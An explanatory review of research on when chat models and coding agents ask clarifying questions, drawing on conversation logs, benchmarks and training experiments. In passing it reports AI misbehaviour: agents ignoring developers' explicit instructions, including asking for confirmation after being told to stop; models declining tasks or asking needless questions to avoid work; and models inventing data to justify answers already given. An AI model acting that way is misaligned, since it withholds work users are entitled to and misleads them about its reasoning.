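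The study's best-known result is that language models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. The humans were the chatbots' own users, who clarified in 6 per cent of their messages, compared with 2 per cent for the models. But users and assistants have different things to ask about, since the user has just received several paragraphs of text, any of which might be unclear, while the assistant has received a request. Comparing chat models with people doing the same job is more informative, and the people playing the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only about 2 per cent of their messages.

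This does not show that chat models ask as much as people would, because the tasks differ. A hotel booking has a few standard details, while a request for a cover letter can be answered in many ways. The human figure is also imprecise. The published count for MultiWOZ is 980 messages, so if half came from assistants, 2 per cent is about ten messages.

The labels probably hide some of the difference. Someone booking a restaurant table can't do it without asking what time the customer wants to eat, so that is a clarifying question by the definition used earlier. But Shaikh and colleagues define a follow-up as a question that seeks additional information, so many questions of this kind may have counted as follow-ups instead. Users sent 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the chat models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the people playing the assistant.

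Chat models and people playing the assistant differ most clearly in overresponse, which means giving more than the user had reasonably asked for. Chat models did this in 45 per cent of their messages, compared with 5 per cent for people. Effort is probably part of the reason, as in the bartender example.

### Predicting which requests need a question

Shaikh and colleagues also tried to predict, from a user's message alone, how the user would react to the model's answer. They inserted a marker after each user message in WildChat conversations to record what kind of act the user's next message was. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on the marked conversations. The resulting forecaster gives a probability for each marker after a new request, before anyone has answered it.

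The forecaster was only modestly accurate. Given one message that led to a particular reaction and one that did not, it ranked the two correctly about 61 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples, scored 51. The task is hard because a user's reaction also depends on the answer, which is not part of the forecaster's input.

The researchers then built a benchmark called RIFTS. They took the requests the forecaster had been right about, kept those it was most confident about, and removed unsuitable ones. This left 1,740 requests in four groups of similar size.

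| What the user did next | Example of a request | Reply that counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Built on the answer | Suggest a short name for a technical blog | Follow-up question |
| Corrected or reworded the request | "I need to remove a heart" | Clarifying question |
| Sought clarification of the answer | "What causes tailbone pain?" | Clarifying question |
| None of these | Convert one type of text value to another in the Rust programming language | Neither |

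The seven models they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 23 per cent. A model that never asked anything would score 24 per cent, because that is the share of test requests in the last group. The models handled 96 per cent of that group correctly and about 2 per cent of the rest. The reasoning model o3-mini had the best result in any group that required a question, scoring 8 per cent on requests like the one about tailbone pain.

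All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later models seem more likely to ask questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) reports that the newest models it tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62 and 81 per cent on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older models scored below 10 per cent.

The proposed remedy uses the forecaster to choose extra instructions for the model. If the forecaster predicts that the user will have to correct or clarify something, the program tells the model to ask for clarification. If it predicts that the user will build on the answer, the program tells the model to add a follow-up question. Otherwise the program adds nothing. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54 per cent on RIFTS, twice the score of the best unaided model. The model could evidently already ask questions when instructed to, and the hard part was deciding when to ask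 them.

The score does not show that users would be better off. The benchmark treats a user's later trouble as proof that the model should have asked a question, but a different answer might also have prevented the trouble. Someone who asked what a term in the answer meant may have needed a plainer answer. Someone who corrected GPT-3.5 in 2023 might have been satisfied with a better model's first attempt. A reply that listed the common causes of tailbone pain and the symptoms of each would count as wrong, as would one that stated its assumption. The forecaster that controls the switch and the one that selected the test requests were also trained on separate parts of the same dataset, WildChat, so some of the improvement could come from patterns they share that have little to do with what users need.

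### Mentions of research and links to it

Logs also contain evidence about justification. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Ahana Biswas and Yu-Ru Lin examined 489,283 answers, each paired with the user's next message. Nearly two-thirds came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the rest came from a later release of WildChat. The main results come from the 368,644 pairs in which the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it.

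Attribution language, such as references to experts or studies, appeared in 31.9 per cent of the qualifying answers and an explicit web address in 1.33 per cent, a ratio of 24 to 1. Answers with attribution language were hardly more likely to include a link than answers without it.

A program detected attribution language by searching each answer for set patterns, such as "research suggests". It recognised links by their form, which is much more reliable. To check the phrase search, a person read about 20 of the answers it had flagged and judged roughly two-thirds to be correctly flagged. If that proportion held throughout, about 21 per cent of answers would contain detected attribution language and the ratio would be 16 to 1. Because the sample was so small, Biswas and Lin also calculated the ratio for higher and lower accuracies and got between 10 to 1 and 20 to 1. Including attributions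 that the search missed would raise the ratio, but nobody has counted them.

A more serious problem with counting links is that many chat products show their sources in a panel or behind a button, and an exported copy of the conversation may leave these out. Perplexity is a search service known for citing its sources, yet only 0.5 per cent of its answers in the data contain a written web address. Its exports have separate fields for sources, but 39.8 per cent of the Perplexity answers whose wording resembled a citation had no source of any kind in the record. Exports from ChatGPT and Gemini have no comparable field, so a reader of those logs can't tell whether a source appeared on the user's screen.

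The 1.33 per cent figure is therefore the share of answers in which a written link survived in the logs, and users may well have seen more links. This problem affects the result for attribution language less, because the logs preserve the wording of answers best. The count also doesn't distinguish links that support the claim from links that don't. Other researchers have tested that separately.

### When users check or challenge an answer

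Biswas and Lin used another language model, Qwen3-30B, to classify what users did next. Questions such as "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?" counted as checks, and saying there was an error or offering a correction counted as a challenge. Users did one or the other in 28.7 per cent of the qualifying pairs. A person reviewed 200 examples of each label and agreed with 89 per cent of the checks and 92 per cent of the challenges. That review could not measure how many checks and challenges the classifier missed.

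In the other 71.3 per cent, the user carried on without visible objection. Some of these users will have trusted the answer, and others may have checked it elsewhere and found it was right. The study also excludes answers that got no reply, so it does not count users who disbelieved an answer and closed the window.

Biswas and Lin then looked at whether users were more likely to check or challenge answers with particular features. They compared the odds of each reaction with the odds of carrying on, adjusting for topic, position in the conversation, answer length and the system that wrote the answer. When an answer contained a web address, the odds of a check were 1.73 times as high and the odds of a challenge 1.86 times as high. The odds of both were also higher when an answer contained a disclaimer or refusal. Expressions of uncertainty made little difference, with odds ratios of 1.10 for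 checks and 1.04 for challenges.

People may already be suspicious before they see a link, so we can't conclude that links make them suspicious. For example, a user who doubts a claim about vaccines might ask for a source, get a link, and then dispute its content. Links may also be more common in answers about contested subjects, which people would argue about anyway. The adjustment for topic can't remove this effect, because it uses seven broad categories and assigns them from the first message, even though the conversation may later change topic.

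Some of the associations also changed with the setting. Answers with a visible reasoning trace were associated with more challenges in ShareChat and more checks in WildChat. In technical help, uncertain answers were associated with more checks and fewer challenges, perhaps because a programmer who is told that a fault "may be" in the settings asks how to find out. Overall, the features of an answer predicted the user's next move poorly. A model that used only those features scored 0.55, where guessing scores 0.5. One that used the topic, the purpose of the request and the position in the conversation scored 0.59.

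### Why trouble comes in runs

Shaikh and colleagues found that the chance of a user's first turn in WildChat being an addressing act, such as a repair, was 0.12. The chance rose to 0.30 if the previous turn had been one. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. They describe this as a compounding of failures, and it was one reason they built a forecaster that could prompt the model to ask a question before anything went wrong.

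The same figures could arise without any compounding. Suppose 40 per cent of conversations concern difficult requests, in which every user turn has a 30 per cent chance of being a repair, and the other 60 per cent never go wrong. The chance of a repair in the first turn is then 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. But a conversation that has already had a repair must be one of the difficult ones, so the chance of a repair in the next turn is 0.30, even though the first repair has no effect on the second.

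A good question at the start could prevent several repairs if one misunderstanding causes the next, but it might change little if some requests are just difficult, for example because the model can't carry them out.

Biswas and Lin examined this issue for checks and challenges, which overlap with repairs. Users who had just checked or challenged an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to do so at the next opportunity than users who had not. Most of that gap came from differences between conversations. When the researchers compared turns within the same conversation, it fell to −2.9 points. This method tends to underestimate the gap in short conversations, but it was still only 2.7 points in conversations with at least eight qualifying pairs and 3.9 points in those with at least ten. Correcting for the bias gave 7.6 points.

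They also shuffled the order of events within each conversation. In the real order, users who had just challenged an answer challenged the next one 24.6 percentage points more often than users who had just accepted one. In the shuffled order the gap was still 18.3 points, so the sequence accounted for only about a quarter of the original gap. Among conversations with at least five qualifying pairs, users in the tenth with the highest rates of dispute checked or challenged at least 70 per cent of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help than in writing. If repairs follow the same pattern, most of the rise from 0.12 to 0.30 reflects differences between conversations, and a smaller part could come from one misunderstanding leading to another.

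### Questions that models did not ask

A clarification rate of 2 per cent would be reasonable if 3 per cent of requests needed clarification, but very poor if 40 per cent did. Researchers who want to judge the rate have to find the conversations in which the model should have asked, including those in which the user never complained.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. They used Claude Opus 4.6 as the annotator, a much stronger model than the versions of ChatGPT that wrote the replies. It labelled 63 per cent of the conversations as containing some kind of failure. Of these failures, 79 per cent were invisible, meaning that the user gave no sign of having noticed, 12 per cent were visible, and 9 per cent were a mixture.

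One of the most common types of invisible failure was what Potts and Sudhof call the silent mismatch, in which the model pursues a different goal from the user's but its reply is plausible enough that neither remarks on it. In the worked example, the case for asking a clarifying question is strongest in this situation. Silent mismatches alone outnumbered all the visible failures, and they were especially associated with creative writing.

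The 79 per cent figure calls for caution because 63 per cent of the conversations consisted of a single user message and a reply, which left the user no opportunity to complain in the log. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, invisible failures made up 50 per cent of the total. A model also had to guess the user's goal to judge whether a failure had occurred. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94 per cent of the failure labels, but both worked from the same summary of each conversation, which listed features that models had already tagged. Agreement fell to 86 per cent when they read the conversations without the summary.

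To see whether newer models had the same problems, the researchers gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent in the original replies to under 10 per cent. The annotators' tags, which bear more directly on unasked questions, showed a smaller improvement. They marked 39.5 per cent of the original replies as going ahead without clarifying, compared with 21.7 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's. The share tagged as making a silent assumption fell from 15.8 to 10.0 per cent, but the share tagged as delivering too much rose from 17.2 to 27.9 per cent, which would fit a model that covers several readings of a request instead of choosing one.

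These tags are much less reliable than the failure labels. Agreement between annotators had a kappa of 0.21 for going ahead without clarifying and 0.20 for silent assumptions, both closer to chance than to perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the model had asked a clarifying question. Annotators can easily spot a question in a reply, but they often disagree about whether a reply without a question should have included one. The fall from 39.5 to 21.7 per cent is large enough to suggest a real improvement, but neither figure reliably estimates how many requests needed a question.

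### How often coding agents stop to ask

Companies that run chatbots have much larger logs than outside researchers do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands by itself. It reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

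Claude itself sorted the reasons for stopping. The most common, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21 per cent of stops were to gather test results or other diagnostic information, 13 per cent to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12 per cent to ask for missing passwords or access, and 11 per cent to get approval before acting. How many stops count as clarification depends heavily on the definition. A strict definition would include only the 13 per cent, but a broader one could also include the 35 per cent, because a question about which approach to take also asks for a detail the agent needs.

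The pattern is desirable, since complex tasks leave more to decide. However, Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features, such as a mode in which the agent plans before it starts work, also affect the figures.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish them, with data up to September 2026. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask a question in about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5 per cent. These results are less favourable than Anthropic's, which showed the agent stopping to ask more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues describe their figure for questions as much lower than Anthropic's. The agents asked more often when the task was to write code (6.8 per cent of turns)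 than when it was to explain or test it (2.7 per cent).

Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the users. Anthropic's data covers Claude Code users in general, whereas the independent data covers early adopters working on public projects. The project that makes the recording tool accounts for 16 per cent of the independent sessions. Timing is a less likely explanation, because the rates in the independent data stayed fairly stable from January to September. The two research teams may also have defined a stop for clarification differently.

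The number of turns that users wrote is also uncertain. *RealSWE* (2026) examined the first requests in an earlier version of the same dataset and found that other agents or software tools had written more than half of those it reviewed. If such messages are common throughout the dataset, the agent's rate of questions per genuine request was higher than 3 per cent. The rate of interruptions would rise by the same factor, so this can't explain why questions were rarer than interruptions in one dataset and more common in the other.

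Users in the independent data also pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. Few of these complaints may have arisen because the agent didn't ask a question. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted 16,118 breakdowns from 20,574 coding sessions, some of which came from the same source as the independent data. It labelled 27 per cent of the breakdowns as misread intent, and traced 44 per cent of those to a gap in the user's instructions. In one case that a short question would have prevented, a developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and the agent built a page that kept loading as the reader scrolled.

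Together, those two percentages mean that about 12 per cent of the visible breakdowns involved both a misreading and an underspecified request. The estimate is rough, because the model that assigned causes matched the researchers' labels only 72 per cent of the time. In the most common kind of breakdown, at 38 per cent, the agent violated something the developer had stated explicitly. In some of these cases, the developer had told the agent to stop asking for confirmation and it kept asking.

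Agents make most of their decisions without asking the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and an agent that asked about every file name would be unusable. But it is hard to tell which decisions warrant a question. In the pagination example, the agent could treat numbered pages as a technical detail while the developer regarded them as the point of the request.

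### What logs cannot show

A log contains only one reply to each request, so it can't show what would have happened if the model had replied differently. If a user corrects a cover letter three times, a question at the start might have prevented all three corrections, or the user may have needed a draft to react to. Comparing conversations with and without clarifying questions doesn't solve this problem, because models presumably ask more often when a request is unclear, and unclear requests go wrong more often anyway. The same reason may explain why Anthropic's complex tasks had more questions and more interruptions.

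Much of what users do also happens outside the chat. Tang, Chen and colleagues count only breakdowns that a developer complained about in writing, so their figures leave out programmers who delete the agent's code without commenting on it. No study of chat records would count someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine and then takes the wrong dose.

Users also adapt to how a chatbot behaves. People who have found that it always answers immediately may learn to put every detail into their first message, which leaves it less to ask about. Others may stop using it for anything that takes explaining. In both cases, the logs would understate the problems caused by the model not asking questions.

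A developer could avoid the first problem by randomly assigning some users to a version that asks more questions and comparing what they achieve with what other users achieve. Researchers without access to a live product can write the requests themselves, so that they know which detail is missing and can check whether the model asks for it. The drawback is that these requests don't come from real users, whose needs made the logs worth studying.

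## Controlled tests on ambiguous questions and short dialogues

In a controlled test, researchers can give every model the same request, but the instructions they include with it can greatly change the result. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 0.3 per cent of its replies to ambiguous questions in one test and in 77.7 per cent in another. The two tests used different kinds of question, but in the second, researchers also told the model that it could either ask or answer, which probably explains most of the difference.

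### A model in the expert's place

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared messages written by GPT-3.5 with those people had written at the same points in recorded conversations. It used 100 conversations from each of three collections: crowd workers with some training offering emotional support, teachers giving English lessons, and people trying to persuade a stranger to donate to charity. At each turn taken by the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far, with an instruction such as to play a therapist, and had it write the next message.

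GPT-4 labelled the clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see" in the messages. The researchers call all three grounding acts because they help to build common ground. In one lesson, a student claimed to be the leader of the class, something like a president or mayor, and the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead remarked that it was a big responsibility.

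| Share of the expert's messages | Clarifying questions: human, GPT-3.5 | Follow-up questions: human, GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgements: human, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.05%, 0.00% | 27.87%, 10.78% | 12.90%, 1.05% |
| Teaching | 3.77%, 0.57% | 12.04%, 11.56% | 16.59%, 5.68% |
| Persuasion | 0.28%, 0.00% | 8.18%, 1.66% | 6.11%, 1.80% |

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than the humans' to contain a grounding act. The gap varied widely, and in teaching, GPT-3.5 asked almost as many follow-up questions as the teachers. An acknowledgement counted only if the message contained nothing else, so replies that sympathised and then gave advice, including several of GPT-3.5's, did not count.

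The difference in clarifying questions is harder to explain away, because GPT-3.5 asked none in two of the three collections. But the humans seldom asked them either. In the persuasion dialogues, they asked about three per 1,000 messages (0.28 per cent).

Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions when necessary, without overdoing it, raised its rate of clarifying questions in the support conversations from zero to 1.16 per cent. It also raised follow-up questions to 42 per cent of messages, 1.5 times the human supporters' rate. GPT-3.5 asked its clarifying questions at different points from the humans, and their agreement on when to ask was slightly worse than chance. Pairs of therapists and counsellors who wrote the next message at 50 points in the same conversations also agreed only partly on when to ask clarifying questions (kappa = 0.48, based on only four questions).

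### Whether preference training removed the questions

Shaikh and colleagues suspected that training was the cause. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on example dialogues and then gave it preference training, saving ten versions at each stage. They also examined versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained with two common preference methods, DPO and PPO. They concluded that fine-tuning on examples did not improve grounding and that preference training reduced it.

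| Model | Clarifying questions | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Agreement with humans on clarifying (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after example dialogues | 0.47% | 20.03% | 12.08% | 0.12 |
| The same model after DPO | 0.93% | 15.99% | 19.11% | 0.10 |
| Llama 7B before fine-tuning | 3.01% | 15.59% | 15.28% | 0.14 |
| Llama 7B after example dialogues | 2.24% | 15.21% | 16.73% | 0.14 |
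| The same model after DPO | 2.11% | 11.21% | 16.11% | 0.05 |
| The same model after PPO | 2.58% | 12.12% | 14.05% | 0.07 |

Follow-up questions fell in all three comparisons, but clarifying questions did not clearly fall in any. They doubled in Mistral, though only from about five messages to ten, and in Llama they fell slightly with DPO and rose with PPO. The paper reports that PPO reduced grounding acts by an average of 7 per cent, which combines a 20 per cent fall in follow-ups and a 16 per cent fall in acknowledgements with a 15 per cent rise in clarifying questions. The example dialogues are more likely than DPO or PPO to have reduced Llama's clarifying questions, since the rate dropped from 3.01 to 2.24 per cent after them.

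The timing is better evidence for erosion, since Mistral's agreement with the human supporters fell for all three acts as its preference training went on, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. For clarifying questions, however, the difference between the two versions of Mistral in the table is far smaller than the margin of error. Mistral's preference data also disfavoured questions in general. About 14 per cent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18 per cent of the rejected ones. That could explain the loss of follow-ups, but the study doesn't show that preference training made these models ask fewer clarifying questions.

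### Single questions with several answers

Many tests of clarification use AmbigQA, a collection built from questions that people typed into Google. Annotators looked for every plausible answer to each question, and more than half of the questions had several. For instance, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. For each ambiguous question, the collection includes rewrites that each specify one reading.

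In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) drew 1,000 questions from it, 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous. The ambiguous questions came with 2,460 rewrites. The researchers tested six models from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family, with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. The models answered the questions and, separately, judged whether each one was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5-nano, then classified the responses by whether they contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

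The models typically answered more than 95 per cent of the questions and almost never refused. On average, the ten models asked for clarification on 1.2 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Claude Haiku asked most often, at 4.9 per cent.

The passages raised average accuracy from 54 to 67 per cent on clear questions and from 46 to 55 per cent on ambiguous ones. They also cut the average rate of clarifying questions on ambiguous items to 0.4 per cent. The rate fell further on clear items, from 0.9 to 0.1 per cent, so a larger share of the remaining clarifying questions were about ambiguous items. But only two or three clarifying questions remained per model, too few to establish a pattern.

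These rates probably understate how often the models would address ambiguity in an ordinary chat. According to the paper, each model "is asked to answer [the question] directly", but the appendix includes the instructions for judging ambiguity and not those for answering. If the answering instructions did call for a direct answer, a model that asked a clarifying question would have been disobeying them. The classification also had no category for replies that covered several readings or stated an assumption. A reply that named both the 1982 and 2014 versions of Annie would count as a pure answer, although it shows the user what is ambiguous.

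None of the ten models is newer than 2025, and some date from 2023. It is unclear which Claude models were tested, because the text names the 3.5 versions but an appendix table lists the 4.5 versions. According to the log studies, newer models have scored much higher on a different test of asking clarifying questions.

### Whether the models know

The title *Knowing but Not Showing* makes a claim about models' knowledge as well as their behaviour. As evidence, Su and Cardie report that most models correctly labelled 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. But a model that called every question ambiguous would score 100 per cent on this measure. Su and Cardie acknowledge that many models lean towards "ambiguous", and their appendix makes it possible to correct for this by using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of ambiguous questions labelled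 correctly and the percentage of clear questions labelled correctly. A model that guessed or always gave the same label would score 50 per cent.

The table shows six of the models without the Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Balanced accuracy | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
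| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 54.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 59.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 61.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 62.2% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 53.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 50.8% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The ten models averaged 56.2 per cent balanced accuracy, and none exceeded 62.2 per cent. They also called almost half of the rewrites ambiguous, although annotators had written these to have a single reading. The passages mainly pushed models towards calling questions clear, as Su and Cardie say, but they also made nine of the ten somewhat better at telling the two kinds of question apart and raised the average to 60.3 per cent.

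Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar result with older models in *CLAMBER*. They tested five models on 3,600 queries, some of which came from AmbigQA. The queries covered eight kinds of ambiguity, including unclear pronouns and self-contradictory instructions. GPT-3.5 was best at judging whether a query was ambiguous, with an average accuracy of 54 per cent, where guessing would score about 50. The smaller models called most queries ambiguous. Asking the models to analyse each query before judging it raised GPT-3.5's score by three points but lowered one Llama model's by more than four.

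The tests may be part of the problem. Su and Cardie's instructions count a question as ambiguous if, among other things, it "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", and almost any question can be read that way with enough effort. Some labels are also wrong, such as the one Tang and colleagues found on the question about iPhone software in the same collection. Noisy labels pull balanced accuracy towards 50 per cent, so the models may detect ambiguity better than their scores suggest.

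Even so, the models did not reliably identify which questions were ambiguous. They readily called a question ambiguous when someone raised the possibility, but otherwise seldom asked for clarification. This is a problem for any fix that relies on the models' own judgements. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have interrupted 62 per cent of the users whose questions were clear.

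Many of those clarifying questions would not have led to a right answer. GPT-4.1 could answer every rewrite correctly for only 21 per cent of the ambiguous questions. For the rest, it got at least one rewrite wrong, so a user could, for example, answer "Which film do you mean?" and still be given the wrong cast.

### Offering the model a choice

In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) explicitly told the model to answer if the request was clear and to ask for clarification if it was "ambiguous, underspecified, or missing essential information". Each reply had to begin by stating whether it was an answer or a request for clarification. The test used 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Help me write a report." Language models wrote about 95 per cent of them and the rest came from CLAMBER, with human annotators checking the results.

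Every opening request was deliberately ambiguous, so a model's first-turn score is the share of requests for which it asked a clarifying question. The ten models scored between 53 and 89 per cent. GPT-4.1, which almost never asked for clarification in Su and Cardie's test, did so for 62 per cent of requests with an unclear name or referent, the kind closest to "Who played Annie?", and for every request with an unspecified time. The models evidently could ask when the instructions made it an option.

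*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), a test of models that search the web, suggests that this still holds for newer models. In that test, prompting the models to look for ambiguity generally improved their results but did not make them ask reliably.

Luo and colleagues then wrote six replies to a clarifying question, each from a different type of user, to test whether the models would stop asking questions at the right point. In their example, a user wants a three-day trip and the assistant asks about the destination, dates, budget and activities. The scores below are averages across the ten models.

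| Type of user | Example of a reply | Correct next step | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Kyoto, 12 to 14 March, about $800, temples | Answer | 65.8% | 36.8%, 96.6% |
| Refuses to clarify | "Just make the plan for me." | Answer | 44.4% | 14.5%, 72.9% |
| Vague | "Somewhere in Japan in early spring." | Ask | 77.3% | 36.5%, 95.5% |
| Off topic | "Is Japan safe to travel right now?" | Ask | 83.5% | 60.3%, 96.1% |
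| Contradictory | Keep it cheap; actually, make it fancy | Ask | 78.9% | 42.4%, 97.4% |
| Factually wrong | Plan something near the Eiffel Tower in Kyoto | Ask | 73.3% | 38.8%, 93.7% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models have a consistent bias towards answering too early. On the second turn, however, the models did worse when they should have answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked another question 63 per cent of the time after users gave precise details, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 85 per cent of the time after users told it to go ahead. The smallest Qwen model instead answered most users whatever they said, so it had the best score with precise users and the worst with vague ones.

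The researchers also report that performance falls sharply as a dialogue goes on, but much of the fall appears to come from how they calculated the scores. The reasoning model o3 scored 71.8 per cent on the first turn and 46.1 per cent on the second. Its average across the six types of user is 64.2 per cent, and multiplying that by its first-turn score gives 46.1 per cent. The same calculation gives the second-turn scores of all ten models to within a percentage point. This suggests that the second-turn score counts a dialogue as correct only if the model made the right choice on both turns. Such a score falls with every turn even if the model's decisions get no worse, so a model that is right 75 per cent of the time on each turn would score only about 56 per cent on the second.

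Three of the ten models scored higher on the third turn than on the second, with Gemini rising from 64.4 to 79.7 per cent. The third turn leaves out the precise users and those who refused to clarify, the two groups Gemini handled worst.

To address this, Luo and colleagues built ClarifyAgent, in which the model extracts what the user has said, guesses the type of user, tracks which details are missing or in conflict, and then decides whether to ask. This raised the average score of a small Llama model from 71.2 to 88.4 per cent and that of the small Qwen model from 57.9 to 88.0. However, the model chooses from the same six user types used in the test, where the type determines the correct next step. A real user may be precise about the dates, vague about the budget and unwilling to discuss activities, all in one message. When the researchers removed the guess about user type, the method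 still scored 81.5 per cent with Qwen, so not all of the gain depends on that guess.

### What people ask about

People don't always ask for clarification when something is ambiguous, which makes it harder to say when a model should. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 recorded dialogues from a building task in the video game Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see a target structure and gave instructions to the other, the builder, who had to reproduce it from coloured blocks. Experts had already marked the players' questions and the unclear references, such as "the red end" when a row of red blocks had two ends.

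The dialogues contained 182 clarifying questions and 218 requests for confirmation, but hardly any concerned an unclear reference. Of 40 such references, the researchers found only one that was near something a player later asked about. Builders instead asked about the task, such as which colour to use, which way a row should run, or whether they were about to repeat the pattern on the other side. They also often placed the blocks before asking, "like that?"

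This makes sense given the trade-offs discussed earlier. The architect is watching and will notice a misplaced block, which takes only a moment to remove, so acting and then checking takes less effort than working out what "that" meant. Many of the unclear references also made no difference. When an architect says "that's perfect", the builder doesn't need to know whether "that" is the last block or the whole tower.

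Builders sometimes made mistakes. One builder, told to place a block on each side of "the previous one", chose the wrong block and had to redo the work. When the researchers gave a model the same dialogue, ending with that instruction, it asked which block the architect meant.

Madge and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their conclusion that models do the reverse of people, asking more about references and less about the task. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, asked a relevant question about five of the 16 ambiguous references to objects, while the human builders asked about none. The paper gives examples of uncertainty about the task but no count, and in several of them the model asked much the same thing as the human. The clearest difference is that the models never placed blocks and then asked whether they had placed them correctly.

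The instructions also strongly pushed the models to ask questions. A model "MUST include a question" if anything was potentially unclear, and the required format had a space for one. The human builders had no such rule. Each model asked between 276 and 383 questions in all. If the researchers tested all 440 of the points they had identified, the models asked a question at 63 to 87 per cent of them.

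### Reasoning before a question and inside a dialogue

Madge and colleagues suggest that models became able to ask good questions when they learned to reason. In their test, Llama 2 asked no relevant questions about the 16 ambiguous objects, but it asked one when told to think step by step and three when it also saw an example. But the example showed an assistant noticing an ambiguity and asking about it, so the model may just have copied that behavior. The paper also counts Llama 3.2 and 3.3 as reasoning models, although Meta released them as ordinary chat models.

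Other tests give the idea little support. In ClarifyMT-Bench, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the second turn than most of the non-reasoning models. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) reports that reasoning helped models write code from complete requirements but did not substantially improve their questions when requirements were ambiguous. A model can reason at length about the most likely interpretation and then answer it, which is a different skill from recognizing that only the user can resolve the ambiguity.

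A dialogue can also make it harder to reason about a clear request. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) tested eight models on 800 travel problems involving ticket prices, timetables, opening hours, distances and routes. Each problem appeared once on its own with the relevant data, and once as the latest question in a conversation with a travel assistant that had already looked up the same data.

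Seven of the models scored between about 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the problems alone, and all eight did significantly worse in the dialogue. One problem asked for the last train that would arrive before sunset, and sunset was at 19:57 according to the instructions. One model found the right train when given the problem alone, but in the dialogue it recommended a train that arrived at 9:27 pm. This contradicted the model's own reason, which gave sunset as 9:20 pm.

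The researchers read the wrong answers and found that models in the dialogue tended to answer first and justify afterwards. Reasoning written after an answer can't help produce it, and some models seemed to invent data to fit what they had already said. Others declined the task, or asked for clarification when they already had all the information they needed. A clarifying question can therefore be a way to avoid a calculation as well as a sign of care, and a test that only counts questions would give credit for either.

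To find the cause, the researchers changed one feature at a time. Merging the conversation into a single message improved the scores, and spreading the standalone problem over several turns lowered them. Removing the descriptions of the assistant's search tools often helped. Telling the models to play a travel assistant lowered scores for about half of them and shortened their replies. Telling them to take more time over reasoning helped some but left most of the gap. The researchers excluded models with a separate reasoning trace as too slow and expensive for this kind of service. Such models might do better because they can work through the problem before replying to the user.

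### Model judges and fixed labels

Most of these tests use a model to judge the replies, and its reliability depends on what it is judging. A model can detect requests for clarification fairly easily if the prompt shows it what to look for. Shaikh and colleagues found that GPT-4, when given no examples, often confused clarifying questions with follow-ups and had an F1 score of 0.40 out of 1 on clarifying questions. With a few examples, the score rose to 0.85.

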